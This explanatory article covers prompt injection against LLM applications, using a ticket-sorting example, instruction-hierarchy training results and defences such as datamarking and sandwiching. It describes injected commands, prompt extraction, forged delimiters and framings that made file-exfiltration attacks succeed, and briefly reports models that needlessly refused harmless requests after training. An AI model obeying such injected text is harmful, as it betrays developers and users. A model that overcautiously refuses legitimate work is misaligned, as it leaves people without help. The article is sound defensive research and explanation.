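# Prompt injection and the safety of keeping few-shot exemplars and system messages in application code

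## How an application builds a prompt and where attackers can reach it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which text from an untrusted source makes the model act against the instructions of the developer or the user. The text may be a customer's message, an email or a paragraph on a web page. Developers write their instructions in ordinary language, and the application builds the prompt by joining those instructions to the material the model has to work on. Because both reach the model as text, an outsider who supplies some of the material can phrase it as an instruction.

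The developer's instructions raise a second set of concerns. They are stored as text in the application's code, often near a credential that others could use at the developer's expense. Whether they are safe there depends on where the code runs and what an attacker wants.

### What a request contains

Most developers rent a model from a provider such as OpenAI (GPT) or Anthropic (Claude). Their application calls the model through the provider's API (application programming interface), and each call is a web request with a header and a body. The header contains the API key, a long-lived credential that authorises requests and identifies the account to bill. Anthropic requires the key on every request. OpenAI's *API Overview* describes much the same scheme, but with short-lived access tokens as an alternative. The body contains the prompt as a list of messages.

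Every message has a role. The system message contains the developer's standing instructions (OpenAI calls this level the developer message). A user message contains what the person using the application wrote, an assistant message contains the model's answer, and a tool message contains outside data such as a web page or a database result. In its prompt engineering guide, OpenAI compares the developer message to a function in a programming language and the user message to the function's arguments, the values passed to it. Providers also train their models to rank the roles, so the system message should prevail when a user message contradicts it.

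The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the application normally sends the whole conversation every time. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the interface "stateless", and OpenAI likewise treats each text-generation request as independent. A chatbot appears to remember its user because the application keeps resending the earlier messages. As alternatives, Anthropic has a beta feature that stores a conversation until five minutes after its last request, and OpenAI lets a request point to a stored earlier response. OpenAI still bills all the earlier input again, and the application must resend anything the developer passed through the API's separate instructions field. Usually, therefore, a program stores the system message and sends it to the provider with every call.

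Consider a company whose customers report problems through its app. A language model sorts each ticket into a queue; the app files the ticket there and shows the model's answer to the customer. A ticket in the urgent queue rings the on-call engineer at any hour. The developer has written a short system message and three few-shot exemplars, each of them a sample input with its desired output, placed in the prompt to show the model the task. When a ticket arrives, the app sends eight messages:

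| Message | Role | Text | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | system | Sort the support ticket into one queue: billing, technical or urgent. Use urgent only for outages and threats of legal action. Reply with the name of the queue and nothing else. | developer |
| 2 and 3 | user, then assistant | "You charged my card twice in March." Answer: billing | developer (first exemplar) |
| 4 and 5 | user, then assistant | "The export button does nothing when I click it." Answer: technical | developer (second exemplar) |
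| 6 and 7 | user, then assistant | "None of our forty staff can log in this morning." Answer: urgent | developer (third exemplar) |
| 8 | user | "Your last invoice still shows our old address. Please send a corrected one." | customer |

The right answer is "billing". For the next ticket, the app resends messages 1 to 7 unchanged, with a new message 8.

The roles in this list do not show who wrote each message. No customer wrote user messages 2, 4 and 6, and the model did not produce assistant messages 3, 5 and 7. This is normal practice, and Anthropic allows developers to include assistant messages that did not come from Claude. Exemplars can also go inside the system message, which is where OpenAI says developers typically put them. OpenAI's example, which is similar to the ticket sorter, uses three exemplars to label product reviews as positive, negative or neutral. In either layout, the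 last ticket is the only text from outside the company.

### Direct and indirect injection

Suppose the customer with the old address adds a sentence to the ticket telling the model to choose the urgent queue regardless of its other instructions. That sentence is in message 8 with the complaint about the invoice, and nothing in the request distinguishes the command from the material the model is meant to sort. If the model complies, an engineer gets a call at night about a postal address. This is direct prompt injection, in which the person using the application types the injected text.

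The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a passage into French and instead obeyed a counter-instruction inside the passage. A longer prompt that warned the model about such tricks made no difference. A day later the programmer Simon Willison proposed a term for it, as Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, recounts. (The company Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May of that year, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*. It had found the flaw on classification tasks, the same kind of work as sorting tickets.)

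Willison took the name "prompt injection" from SQL injection, an attack on websites that insert a visitor's input directly into database commands. A visitor who types a fragment of code into the name field can make the database run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats the input as code. Willison at first hoped language models could do the same, with one parameter for instructions and another for data, but by April 2023 he thought this was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture.

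A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and at that level nothing separates commands from data. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues from this in a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, that developers may never be able to rule out prompt injection as they can SQL injection. OpenAI's comparison with a function and its arguments fairly describes what the developer intends, but a model has only learned to follow the separation that a programming language enforces. Prompt injection remains first on the 2026 list of risks to language-model applications from OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

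Until early 2023, most discussion assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described attacks by third parties, which they called indirect prompt injection. An application that fetches web pages or reads email puts text from strangers into its prompts, and a stranger can plant instructions in that text to attack an honest user's session. The researchers demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools, and test applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and they found that text on the page affected the model even when the user could not see it.

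The ticket sorter is open to this only if it has a source of outside text. Suppose the developer adds a feature that fetches any page linked in a ticket and adds its contents to the prompt as a tool message. If a customer reports trouble with an online shop and links to it in good faith, whoever controls the shop's page can put text in the prompt without having an account or ever using the app.

Greshake and colleagues list other routes besides web pages, including emails sent to a person whose assistant reads the inbox, code in public repositories, and documents that an application searches. An attacker can also get the user to deliver the injection, by publishing a snippet on a web page that carries extra instructions when someone copies it and pastes it into a chatbot. The attacker's words then arrive in a message from an innocent user, so the role label doesn't help identify the attacker.

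The same text can be a direct or an indirect injection, depending on whether the attacker is a user of the system. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate hides an instruction in the CV. The candidate has no access to the system, so the injection is indirect. An injection sent to the ticket sorter would also be indirect if support staff ran the sorter over an inbox of customers' emails, because the staff would be its users and the customers third parties. In the setup described above, customers type into the company's own app, so they are its users and an injection in a ticket is direct.

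Prompt injection can happen without an attacker. Willison (2025), in the series of posts *Prompt injection*, describes a demonstration chatbot that answered questions from the documentation of one of Willison's own programs. When asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot replied as a gerbil because its search had found release notes containing a sample prompt for making a model play one.

### Jailbreaks and prompt extraction

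People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, a different attack that tries to make a model produce content its maker trained it to refuse. A customer who uses the ticket form to coax weapon-making advice out of the model is attempting a jailbreak. A customer who wants an invoice treated as an emergency isn't asking for anything models are trained to refuse, since "urgent" is one of the three answers the developer wants the model to give. Willison uses "prompt injection" only when a trusted prompt and untrusted input are joined in the same string.

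The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters when a developer buys protection. A filter trained to recognise jailbreaks may pass an email that asks an assistant to forward the latest sales figures to a stranger, since only the source of the request makes it harmful. Willison considers an embarrassing screenshot the most common result of a jailbreak, whereas the harm from an injection depends on what the application can do. The two attacks also overlap. Many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system message, where an injection can override them, and jailbreaking techniques can defeat filters meant to catch injections.

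Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system message or exemplars in its answers. Willison described using injection for this in the same post that introduced the term. In one of his examples, GPT-3 repeated a translation prompt in its output. In another, a real case, a recruitment company's Twitter bot that replied automatically to posts about remote work revealed its initial instructions to a member of the public.

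### Three things an outsider can do

An outsider could change what the prompt does, read the prompt, or use the developer's API key. In the ticket sorter, each of these can happen without the other two, though developers tend to treat them as a single question of whether the prompt is "safe".

The customer whose ticket gets the model to put an invoice in the urgent queue has changed what the prompt does. The customer doesn't need to know the system message to do this and only has to guess that the company handles some tickets faster than others. The ticket is the only part of the prompt the customer has seen. The API key is out of reach because it travels in the request header, and the model receives only the messages. Questioning the model therefore can't reveal the key, unless the developer has pasted a key or password into the prompt itself. Some developers do, and OWASP's *LLM07:2025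 System Prompt Leakage* includes that mistake among its attack scenarios.

Someone can read the prompt without changing how the app sorts tickets. If they find the system message in a copy of the app's code, they learn that a threat of legal action makes a ticket urgent, but later tickets still go where the developer intended. They could then write a ticket that falsely threatens to sue, but that is lying to the company, and it works on human clerks too. Extracting the prompt through the model's answers usually requires the model to depart from its instructions at least once, and how often this succeeds has to be measured. OWASP points out that people can also work out many of a system's rules by using it and watching its responses, so a patient customer could slowly learn what makes a ticket urgent without seeing the code or injecting anything.

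People disagree about how much a leaked prompt matters. Willison remarked in 2022 that a carefully written prompt might be a start-up's most valuable property. OWASP says developers should not treat the system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control, and that the fault lies in whatever depended on the prompt staying hidden. Its example is a bank whose chatbot has the daily transaction limit in its system message. A customer who reads the limit can do little harm if the bank's own software enforces it, but a great deal if only the model does. OWASP's view seems right for the ticket sorter, because its rule about legal threats would be only mildly awkward to publish and its exemplars are invented. A leak would do more harm if the exemplars were copied from real customers' tickets.

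Anyone who obtains the API key can send the provider requests unrelated to tickets, with any system message or none, and the developer pays for them. OpenAI warns that this can lead to unexpected charges and access to some account data. The attacker doesn't need to see the ticket prompt, which keeps working as before.

The app's own user has advantages over a third party who plants text on a web page. The user can try repeatedly, sees each answer, and may have the app's code on a phone. The third party has to write the text in advance and normally sees no reply, because the ticket sorter answers the customer. To read the prompt, the third party needs the model to send it out, and Greshake and colleagues describe how an application's tools can provide the channel. The difference matters less in a public app, where anyone can sign up as a user.

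### Client and server

OpenAI tells developers to keep production prompts in their application code, where they can review and test them like the rest of the program. It had also offered to store reusable prompts itself, but scheduled that feature for shutdown on 30 November 2026. OpenAI also tells developers never to expose an API key in browsers or apps. Developers can follow both instructions because application code can run on their own server, where the key is not exposed, instead of on the user's device.

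Server code runs on a computer that the developer controls. The customer's phone sends the ticket to that computer, which adds messages 1 to 7, attaches the key, calls the provider and returns one word. The customer has no copy of the system message or the key, and can reach the prompt only through message 8 and the answer to it. Client-side code runs on the customer's device, in a browser or a mobile app. If the ticket sorter builds its request there, every customer has a copy of the system message, the exemplars and the key, and can read them without asking the model anything.

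If the client builds the request, its user can change the prompt directly. The user can rewrite message 1 or replace the exemplars instead of trying to persuade the model from inside message 8. Moving only the API key to a server does not prevent this. The server, usually called a backend proxy, attaches the key to whatever messages arrive, so unless it checks them, a customer can spend the developer's money without seeing the key.

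Putting the whole request on the server closes those routes but doesn't reduce the risk of injection, because the ticket and the linked page still go into the prompt. Server code can also leak through the repository where programmers store and share it. OpenAI describes keys committed to source code as a common cause of compromise, and it recommends that the server load the key from an environment variable or a key management service, which keeps the key out of the code. The system message can stay in the repository as long as it contains nothing the developer would mind a stranger reading.

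## How models tell system, user and tool messages apart

The ticket sorter sends a list of eight messages, but a language model, even a chat model, takes a single sequence of tokens and continues it. Software first has to convert the list into that sequence, and the model receives only the role information that the sequence includes.

### From message list to token sequence

The conversion follows a chat template, a format that writes the messages out one after another and adds role markers, which are reserved tokens that show where a message starts or stops and which role it has. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a popular library of open models, explains that the template often ends with the marker that opens an assistant message. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

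For the ticket sorter, the result looks roughly like this, with the markers put into words and two of the three exemplars left out:

> *(system message starts)* Sort the support ticket into one queue: billing, technical or urgent. Use urgent only for outages and threats of legal action. Reply with the name of the queue and nothing else. *(message ends) (user message starts)* You charged my card twice in March. *(message ends) (assistant message starts)* billing *(message ends)* … *(user message starts)* Your last invoice still shows our old address. Please send a corrected one. *(message ends) (assistant message starts)*

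The model then supplies the next token, which should be "billing".

Real templates differ. Hugging Face compares two chat models fine-tuned from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One has markers only for the start and end of the user's messages, and the other labels each message with its speaker. Either model would perform far worse with the other's markers, because each learned to chat from text in its own format. A developer who uses a hosted model doesn't normally see the template, because the provider applies it after the request arrives. OpenAI publishes the code that applies the template for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models.

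The markers show where the customer's text begins and ends but not which parts of it are commands, so an injected demand for the urgent queue would fall between the same two markers as the old address.

### Why models have to learn the order of priority

A language model's design doesn't force it to act on a marker. Gupta and Tembey (2026) point out in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers of the network, with no hard barrier between them. At most, the model can have a strong tendency to treat text differently depending on the marker before it.

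Models learn to follow system messages partly from ordinary training data. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that this data includes huge numbers of recorded conversations in which the assistant almost always follows the system message. Models pick up the habit even if nobody set out to teach it. The habit also gives attackers a reason to forge the markers, and the same paper cites earlier attacks that disguised tool output as a more privileged message.

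Providers also deliberately train models to follow this order, which is called the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI's version ranks system messages first, followed by developer, user and tool messages. OpenAI reserves the system level for itself, so message 1 of the ticket sorter ranks second there, as a developer message. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, each policy has its own level of authority. A user can override the default against abuse by asking for a roast, but neither users nor developers can override the hard safety rules.

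*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, defines the hierarchy exactly. The definition starts with the set of all possible responses and goes through the roles from highest to lowest. At each role, it keeps only the responses that the role's instructions allow. If that would leave no responses, it ignores that role's instructions and leaves the set unchanged.

In the ticket sorter, message 1 allows only three one-word responses, and it rules out "urgent" for a ticket about an old address. No response can satisfy both message 1 and the customer's demand for "urgent", so the model should ignore the demand. The conflict is clear because the developer wrote down when a ticket counts as urgent. If message 1 had only listed the three queues, the conflict would be much less clear, and a model that obeyed the customer could still be respecting the hierarchy.

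Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), who introduced the idea in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed a stricter rule for narrow tasks such as summarising a text. They argued that the text can't contain a legitimate instruction, so the model should treat all of it as material to work on. That rule suits the ticket sorter better because it doesn't depend on how carefully the developer worded message 1.

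### Early training: GPT-3.5 Turbo

Wallace and colleagues, also at OpenAI, thought that the models of the time often gave a developer's instructions no more weight than text from users or strangers. They built training examples to change this, including some that taught the model to accept harmless requests from lower-ranked roles. For these, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces and placed the pieces in messages of different rank. They then trained the model to give the answer it would have given if the whole request had been in the system message.

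In other examples the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking one. For narrow tasks, the researchers first got good answers by adding a warning to treat the text as data. They threw out the cases where the injection worked anyway and trained the model on the rest without the warning. For web browsing, they trained a second model to plant instructions in search results and rewarded it for confusing the first model.

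The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow the hierarchy and compared it with a version trained only on general abilities. Robustness rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain in resistance to prompt extraction. It rose by up to 34% on types of attack deliberately left out of the training data, such as jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Training also worked much better than explaining the hierarchy in a system message.

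The model became more likely to refuse both innocent questions about its system message and harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. Wallace and colleagues expected more data to fix this, but expected their models to remain vulnerable to powerful attacks.

### IH-Challenge

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with IH-Challenge, a public dataset for reinforcement learning, where a model tries out responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026), which announced the dataset, describes three problems with simply generating conversations that contain conflicting instructions and rewarding the model for following the right one.

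A model may break the higher-priority instruction because the instruction is hard, not because it gave priority to the wrong role. IH-Challenge therefore uses very easy instructions, such as answering only "yes" or "no". Many conflicts are also matters of judgement, and if a second language model scores the responses, the model in training can learn to exploit the scorer's mistakes. IH-Challenge instead checks each response with a short Python program. The program only tests whether the response satisfies the higher-priority instruction, so it works no matter what the lower-priority message contains.

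The remaining problem is that a model can learn shortcuts, such as refusing whenever it sees the word "password". Such a model would never leak a password, but it also couldn't help with ordinary questions about passwords. To counter this, the dataset includes tasks in which a harmless request looks forbidden and refusing counts as failure. In one of them, the higher-ranking message includes a password and a note that it isn't confidential. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding needless refusals dropped from 0.950 to 0.831.

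Each task has a fixed higher-ranking message, its checking program and an empty slot for the lower-ranking message. During training, an attacking model without safety guardrails writes a message for the slot, tries it on the current version of the model being trained, sees whether the response failed the check, and revises the message until it runs out of attempts. The attacks therefore get harder as the model being trained improves. Some tasks resemble the ticket sorter. In one, the model has to find the last city named in a message and return it in a fixed format, choosing from a list of seven.

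OpenAI trained GPT-5 Mini on this material and called the result GPT-5 Mini-R, an internal model. Higher scores are better throughout:

| Test | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-5 Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| TensorTrust (attacks from an online game), system against user | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| TensorTrust, developer against user | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Conversations where system and user conflict | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Conversations where developer and user conflict | 0.83 | 0.95 |
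| Conversations where system and developer conflict | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| OpenAI's own prompt injection test | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| CyberSecEval 2 (academic prompt injection test) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Chat answers preferred to those of o1, an older OpenAI model | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

For the ticket sorter, the rows for conflicts between developer and user messages matter most, and both improved a lot. The unchanged score for conflicts between system and developer messages matters more to OpenAI than to a company sorting tickets. The drops in the two chat scores matter for a product whose users want conversation, but hardly for one that answers in a single word. OpenAI's announcement lists both drops under the heading "No capability regressions", though Guo and colleagues call them slight regressions. Scores on science and mathematics questions stayed about the same.

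I would read the perfect score on OpenAI's own injection test with some caution, because the test is a fixed set of attacks. Guo and colleagues also hired 127 people to attack the models on IH-Challenge tasks and let them refine their attempts. Those who succeeded against a given model on a given type of task shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded against GPT-5 Mini on 36.2% of tasks, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and against GPT-5 Mini-R on 11.7%, with an average of 52.

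That is a large improvement against human attackers who could adapt, but the tests used the kinds of task the model had trained on. The researchers also trained another model to attack a frozen copy of GPT-5 Mini-R, and the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

Other groups are extending the method. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models to enforce a five-level hierarchy, while earlier published recipes had three or four levels. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) pairs two text-processing instructions and runs a small program for each to produce a right and a wrong response without a judge.

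### Models that side with the user

Independent tests of whether models respect the hierarchy have given much worse results, at least for older models. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) used conflicts simple enough for a program to check which instruction the model had followed. For example, the system message might require at least ten sentences and the user message fewer than five. Other conflicts concerned language, capital letters, length in words and the use of certain keywords. The study combined six conflicts with 100 everyday writing tasks and tested each combination twice, swapping which instruction went in the system message and which in the user message, for a total of 1,200 test cases.

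When six models from 2024 received only one of two conflicting instructions, they followed it 74.8% to 90.8% of the time. When they received both, the average rate at which they followed the system message ranged from 9.6% for Qwen2.5-7B to 45.8% for GPT-4o mini. The rate was 40.8% for GPT-4o and 29.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Which instruction a model followed often depended on its own habits. For instance, all six tended to use lower case rather than capitals.

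A further experiment is stronger evidence against the idea that roles determined which instructions these models followed. The researchers labelled the two instructions in the text and added a sentence about which one to follow in a conflict. Llama-3.1-70B's obedience rose from 14.2% to 75.8% when that sentence was in the system message, and to 79.7% when it was in the user message. The model could clearly follow an explicit order of priority, but it made little difference which role the explanation came from.

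The users in this study were not attackers, though. Siding with a user who reasonably asks for a short answer is a milder failure than forwarding that user's email to a stranger. Geng and colleagues also found a sign that hierarchy training helps. When the GPT-4o models mentioned the conflict in their answer, they almost never followed the user's instruction, which the researchers attributed to the training that Wallace and colleagues described.

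More recent models vary widely. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight of them on 41 similar conflicts, with a design partly inspired by IHEval, a 2025 benchmark for the instruction hierarchy. Their study has a control that Geng and colleagues' main comparison lacks. A model might follow the system message because it tends to follow that particular instruction anyway, or because the instruction came first. So the researchers also put both instructions in the user message, measured how often the model followed the same one there, and subtracted that rate from the rate with the system message to isolate the effect of the system role.

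Three models followed an instruction more often when it came in the system role: Gemma-4-31B by 45 percentage points, gpt-oss-20b by 20 and Gemma-4-E4B by 19. The role made almost no difference in two models. One of these was Gemma-3-27B, whose chat template has no system role and pastes the system text into the user's message, so nothing marks it as system text. Two Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B followed an instruction less often when it came in the system role, by 29, 26 and 15 points respectively.

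When instructions conflicted, the eight models followed the system message between 10% and 96% of the time, although each followed the same instructions at least 94% of the time when there was no conflict. The Llamas almost always stopped following the system message when the user's message was written like a jailbreak, but Gemma-4-31B did not. A developer who moves the ticket sorter to another model could therefore lose most of the system message's protection without changing the prompt.

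Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024, do badly in both studies, and within the newer Gemma 4 family the effect of the system role grows with model size, which suggests progress. But all the conflicts tested concern format and style, chosen because a program can check them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues leave open whether models settle conflicts about safety the same way.

### Role confusion

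A model that follows the wrong message might have failed to identify the message's source, or it might have identified the source and followed the message anyway. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) favours the second explanation for conflicts between system and user messages. Zeng found that these conflicts leave a clear trace early in the model's processing, and concluded that the model detects them but has no stable rule for prioritising the system message.

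Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a result compatible with this in Llama-3.1-8B. Using the model's internal activity, they could predict with 97% accuracy which of the conflicting instructions it would follow, compared with 80% using only the type of conflict and the wording. On a smaller set of four conflicts, they raised compliance with the system message from 13% to 53% by adding a suitable signal to that activity.

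Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that a model works out who is speaking mainly from how the text sounds, and less from the role marker. On their account, a command on a web page succeeds when it sounds like something a user would write, even though its role marker labels it as part of a tool message.

Testing this required measuring which role a model assigns to a piece of text. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the model's internal activity. Training the probe on ordinary conversations would not work here, because user messages both carry the user marker and sound like users, so the probe could learn to detect either the marker or the writing style.

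Ye and colleagues instead took passages of neutral web text and put each one after every role marker in turn (system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool). The words were the same after every marker, so the probe could succeed only by learning how the markers affect the model's internal activity. For any token, the probe gives a probability for each role. They call the probability of the user role "Userness" and that of the tool role "Toolness".

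The first test of the probes used a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning, against 3% for the user's text. With all the markers removed, the probability for the reasoning was still 83%, though it should have dropped sharply if the probe had learned only the markers. The style of the text had produced much the same internal state as the marker.

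The researchers tested the conflict that matters for indirect injection by putting users' text from 200 real conversations behind the tool marker. Across four models, Userness stayed between 76% and 88%, and Toolness never went above 20%. If the marker decided the role, Userness should have dropped to about zero.

They then tested whether these readings predict whether attacks succeed. An agent, a model that can use tools, had to summarise a web page containing a hidden command to send off a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but surrounded it with 212 different framings, which changed how much it seemed to come from a user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the Userness of the command was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Plain statements about who was speaking were enough to raise the reading. Ye and colleagues also used this principle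 to build their own attack, which succeeded about 60% of the time against six models that had resisted almost all standard attacks.

A framing could raise Userness and persuade the model by a separate route, in which case higher Userness would not be what made the attack succeed. The researchers partly address this by comparing framings that claimed the same role, among which higher Userness still went with more successful attacks. A probe can also measure a property accurately without identifying what causes the behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that the direction that best separated the two outcomes in Llama's activity did almost nothing when they used it to steer the model.

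Gupta and Tembey, who work at a security company, have since tried an adapted role probe on two other models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used it to measure how much outside text looked to the model like part of the system message. Given one successful attack and one harmless document, the probe scored the attack higher about 82% of the time on Qwen and 80% on Gemma, where guessing would give 50%. For failed attacks, the figures were 63% and 76%. These results fit the role-confusion account. But a measure of how much attention the model gives to its original instruction separated successful attacks from harmless documents better, at 95% and 89%, so role confusion may be only part of the explanation. The study is exploratory, and the researchers warn that differences in wording or length could explain some of the gap.

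Role confusion also affects the system message. Ye and colleagues found that text looks less like system text to the model the further it is from the beginning of the sequence, and that inserting extra system markers doesn't help. They give this as the reason long system messages lose authority towards the end. In the ticket sorter, message 1 is three sentences long and comes first. A developer with several pages of rules would do well to put the security rules near the top.

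### A real boundary or a memory of attacks

These findings allow two views of hierarchy training. The optimistic view is that it steadily teaches models to respect roles. GPT-5 Mini-R improved on tasks unlike its training data and against human attackers who kept changing their approach. It also improved against attacks that Guo and colleagues had held back from training. Some of these inserted a fake system message, which should work if models tell roles apart by style alone.

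Ye and colleagues take the pessimistic view that current models have memorised what attacks look like. They cite tests in which human attackers succeeded nearly 100% of the time against models with almost perfect benchmark scores. A model that relies on memory must be trained on each new phrasing, and it will treat legitimate requests that resemble attacks as suspicious. The needless refusals by Wallace and colleagues' model seem to be examples of this second problem, and the refusals that returned when Guo and colleagues removed the tasks against over-refusal may be too.

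The two views conflict less than they seem to, because results from gpt-oss-20b support both. In the study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, the model gave real weight to the system role. In the study by Ye and colleagues, it treated text in a tool message as a user's. The 20-point advantage of the system role comes from a comparison in which both instructions had the same plain style, so the role marker could determine the result. An attacker can choose a style that counteracts the marker. Training has probably given the marker some influence without making it decisive. That would help a good deal against an ordinary customer who asks for something they shouldn't, but less against someone who studies the model.

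The study by Ye and colleagues doesn't settle what more training would do. It examined four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and GPT-5 Mini-R was not among them. Ye and colleagues suggest using role probes to test defences. Anyone can download gpt-oss and the IH-Challenge dataset, so a researcher could measure the Userness of user-like text in tool messages, train gpt-oss on IH-Challenge, and measure again using writing styles that never appeared in the training.

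If training teaches the model a real boundary between roles, Userness in tool messages should fall sharply, Toolness should rise, and attacks should succeed equally rarely whatever style they imitate. If training only teaches the model to recognise more known attacks, it should resist those attacks without any change in the probe readings, and attackers with time to look for new phrasings should regain most of their earlier success. The probe alone could mislead, since a model might track roles in a way that a simple classifier misses. The experiment would therefore also need a new attacker, trained against the finished model for long enough to show whether its success rate levels off. The attacker that Guo and colleagues trained against GPT-5 Mini-R was still improving, which for now favours the pessimistic view.

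## Putting untrusted text into a prompt

A developer who rents a model can't change how the provider trained it to rank the roles, but controls the line of code that puts outside text next to the company's instructions. In the ticket sorter, the outside text is the ticket, any page it links to, and any exemplar taken from past customers' tickets. The developer chooses which message this text goes into, and can mark, clean or reject the text before adding it to the prompt.

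### Three ways to assemble the request

The simplest version joins everything into one string and sends it as a single user message:

`prompt = instructions + exemplars + ticket`

The running example instead sends eight messages, with the ticket in its own message. A third version keeps the instructions in the system message but puts the ticket in a tool message, as though the model had looked it up. The application then also has to write an assistant message in which the model appears to call the tool.

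| Assembly | Where the ticket goes | What the assembly protects |
|---|---|---|
| One string | At the end of the only user message | Nothing. The instructions have the same rank as the ticket, and the ticket can imitate any heading the developer used |
| Separate messages | In a user message of its own | The higher rank of the instructions, and the boundary around the ticket |
| Tool message | In a tool message, after an assistant message asking for it | The same, with the ticket at the lowest rank |

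In 2024, the security firm Include Security recommended sending a prompt as separate messages rather than one string, and compared this to the prepared statements that protect databases from SQL injection. It also warned developers not to insert a user's text into the system message, since that removes the benefit. Separate messages offer weaker protection than prepared statements, because the provider joins them into one sequence and the role markers only weakly affect how the model treats the text. Separating the messages also does not protect the API key.

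### Delimiters, warnings and spotlighting

Within any of these assemblies, code can treat the text before it goes in. The common treatments are:

| Treatment | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and a warning | The ticket | The ticket between two marks, plus a sentence in the system message saying to treat everything between them as data |
| Datamarking | The ticket | The ticket with a special character in place of every space, plus a sentence explaining this |
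| Encoding | The ticket | The ticket in a code such as base64, which a capable model can read, plus a sentence explaining this |
| Removal of role markers | The ticket | The ticket without any text that the chat template reserves |
| Validation of typed variables | A short value, such as an invoice number | The same value if it has the expected form, and otherwise an error |

Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft tested the first three, which they call spotlighting, in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024). They wrote 1,000 synthetic documents, each containing a variation of an injected instruction to drop the task and answer with a single keyword. GPT-3.5 Turbo followed the instruction in about 60% of the documents it was asked to summarise. A warning alone made almost no difference, but a warning with delimiters halved the rate.

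The researchers still advise against plain delimiters. They assume the attacker has read the system message and so knows the closing delimiter. If the attacker types it in the middle of a document, the text after it seems to come from the developer.

Datamarking has no closing mark for an attacker to forge. It cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's attack success rate from about 50% to 3% on summaries, and to 8% on questions about a document. GPT-4's rate on the question task was 1%. The marks did not hurt performance on four standard language benchmarks. But an injected command without spaces would get no marks, so Hines and colleagues suggest placing the marks at random positions and choosing a new mark for every request. An attacker has a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of guessing a mark of *k* characters from a set of *N*, or about 1 in 24 million for five characters from a set of 30.

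Encoding did best, with 0% on summaries and 1.8% on questions. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo often misread encoded text, so the method only suits more capable models. The encoding also has to be one that an attacker can't exploit. With a simple letter-swapping cipher, an attacker could write nonsense that the application turns into a readable command.

Hines and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know why spotlighting works, though they hoped the marks would help the model identify where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a paper on Google's models, reports tests of a version that inserted marks into emails every eight characters. The results suggested that the marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of typical attack phrases. If so, the model recognises fewer of the commands but is no better at identifying their source.

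Warnings seem to work better on newer models than they did on GPT-3.5 Turbo. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long command-line tasks. On a subset of cases where attacks often succeeded, adding instructions to the prompt cut the average success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while separate safety classifiers cut it only to about 44%. The instructions also affected the agents' ordinary work, more for some models than for others.

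More time to reason helps a model follow a warning about injected instructions. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) prompted the open model QwQ-32B not to follow instructions in the data. The model ignored about 35% of injected instructions when it could reason for 100 tokens, and about 75% with 16,000.

Some developers also repeat the task after the untrusted text, a technique called sandwiching. In *Heads of Security* (2026), this reduced the success rate of basic injections against an undefended Llama model from 46% to 10%, but a stronger version of the same injections still succeeded 59% of the time.

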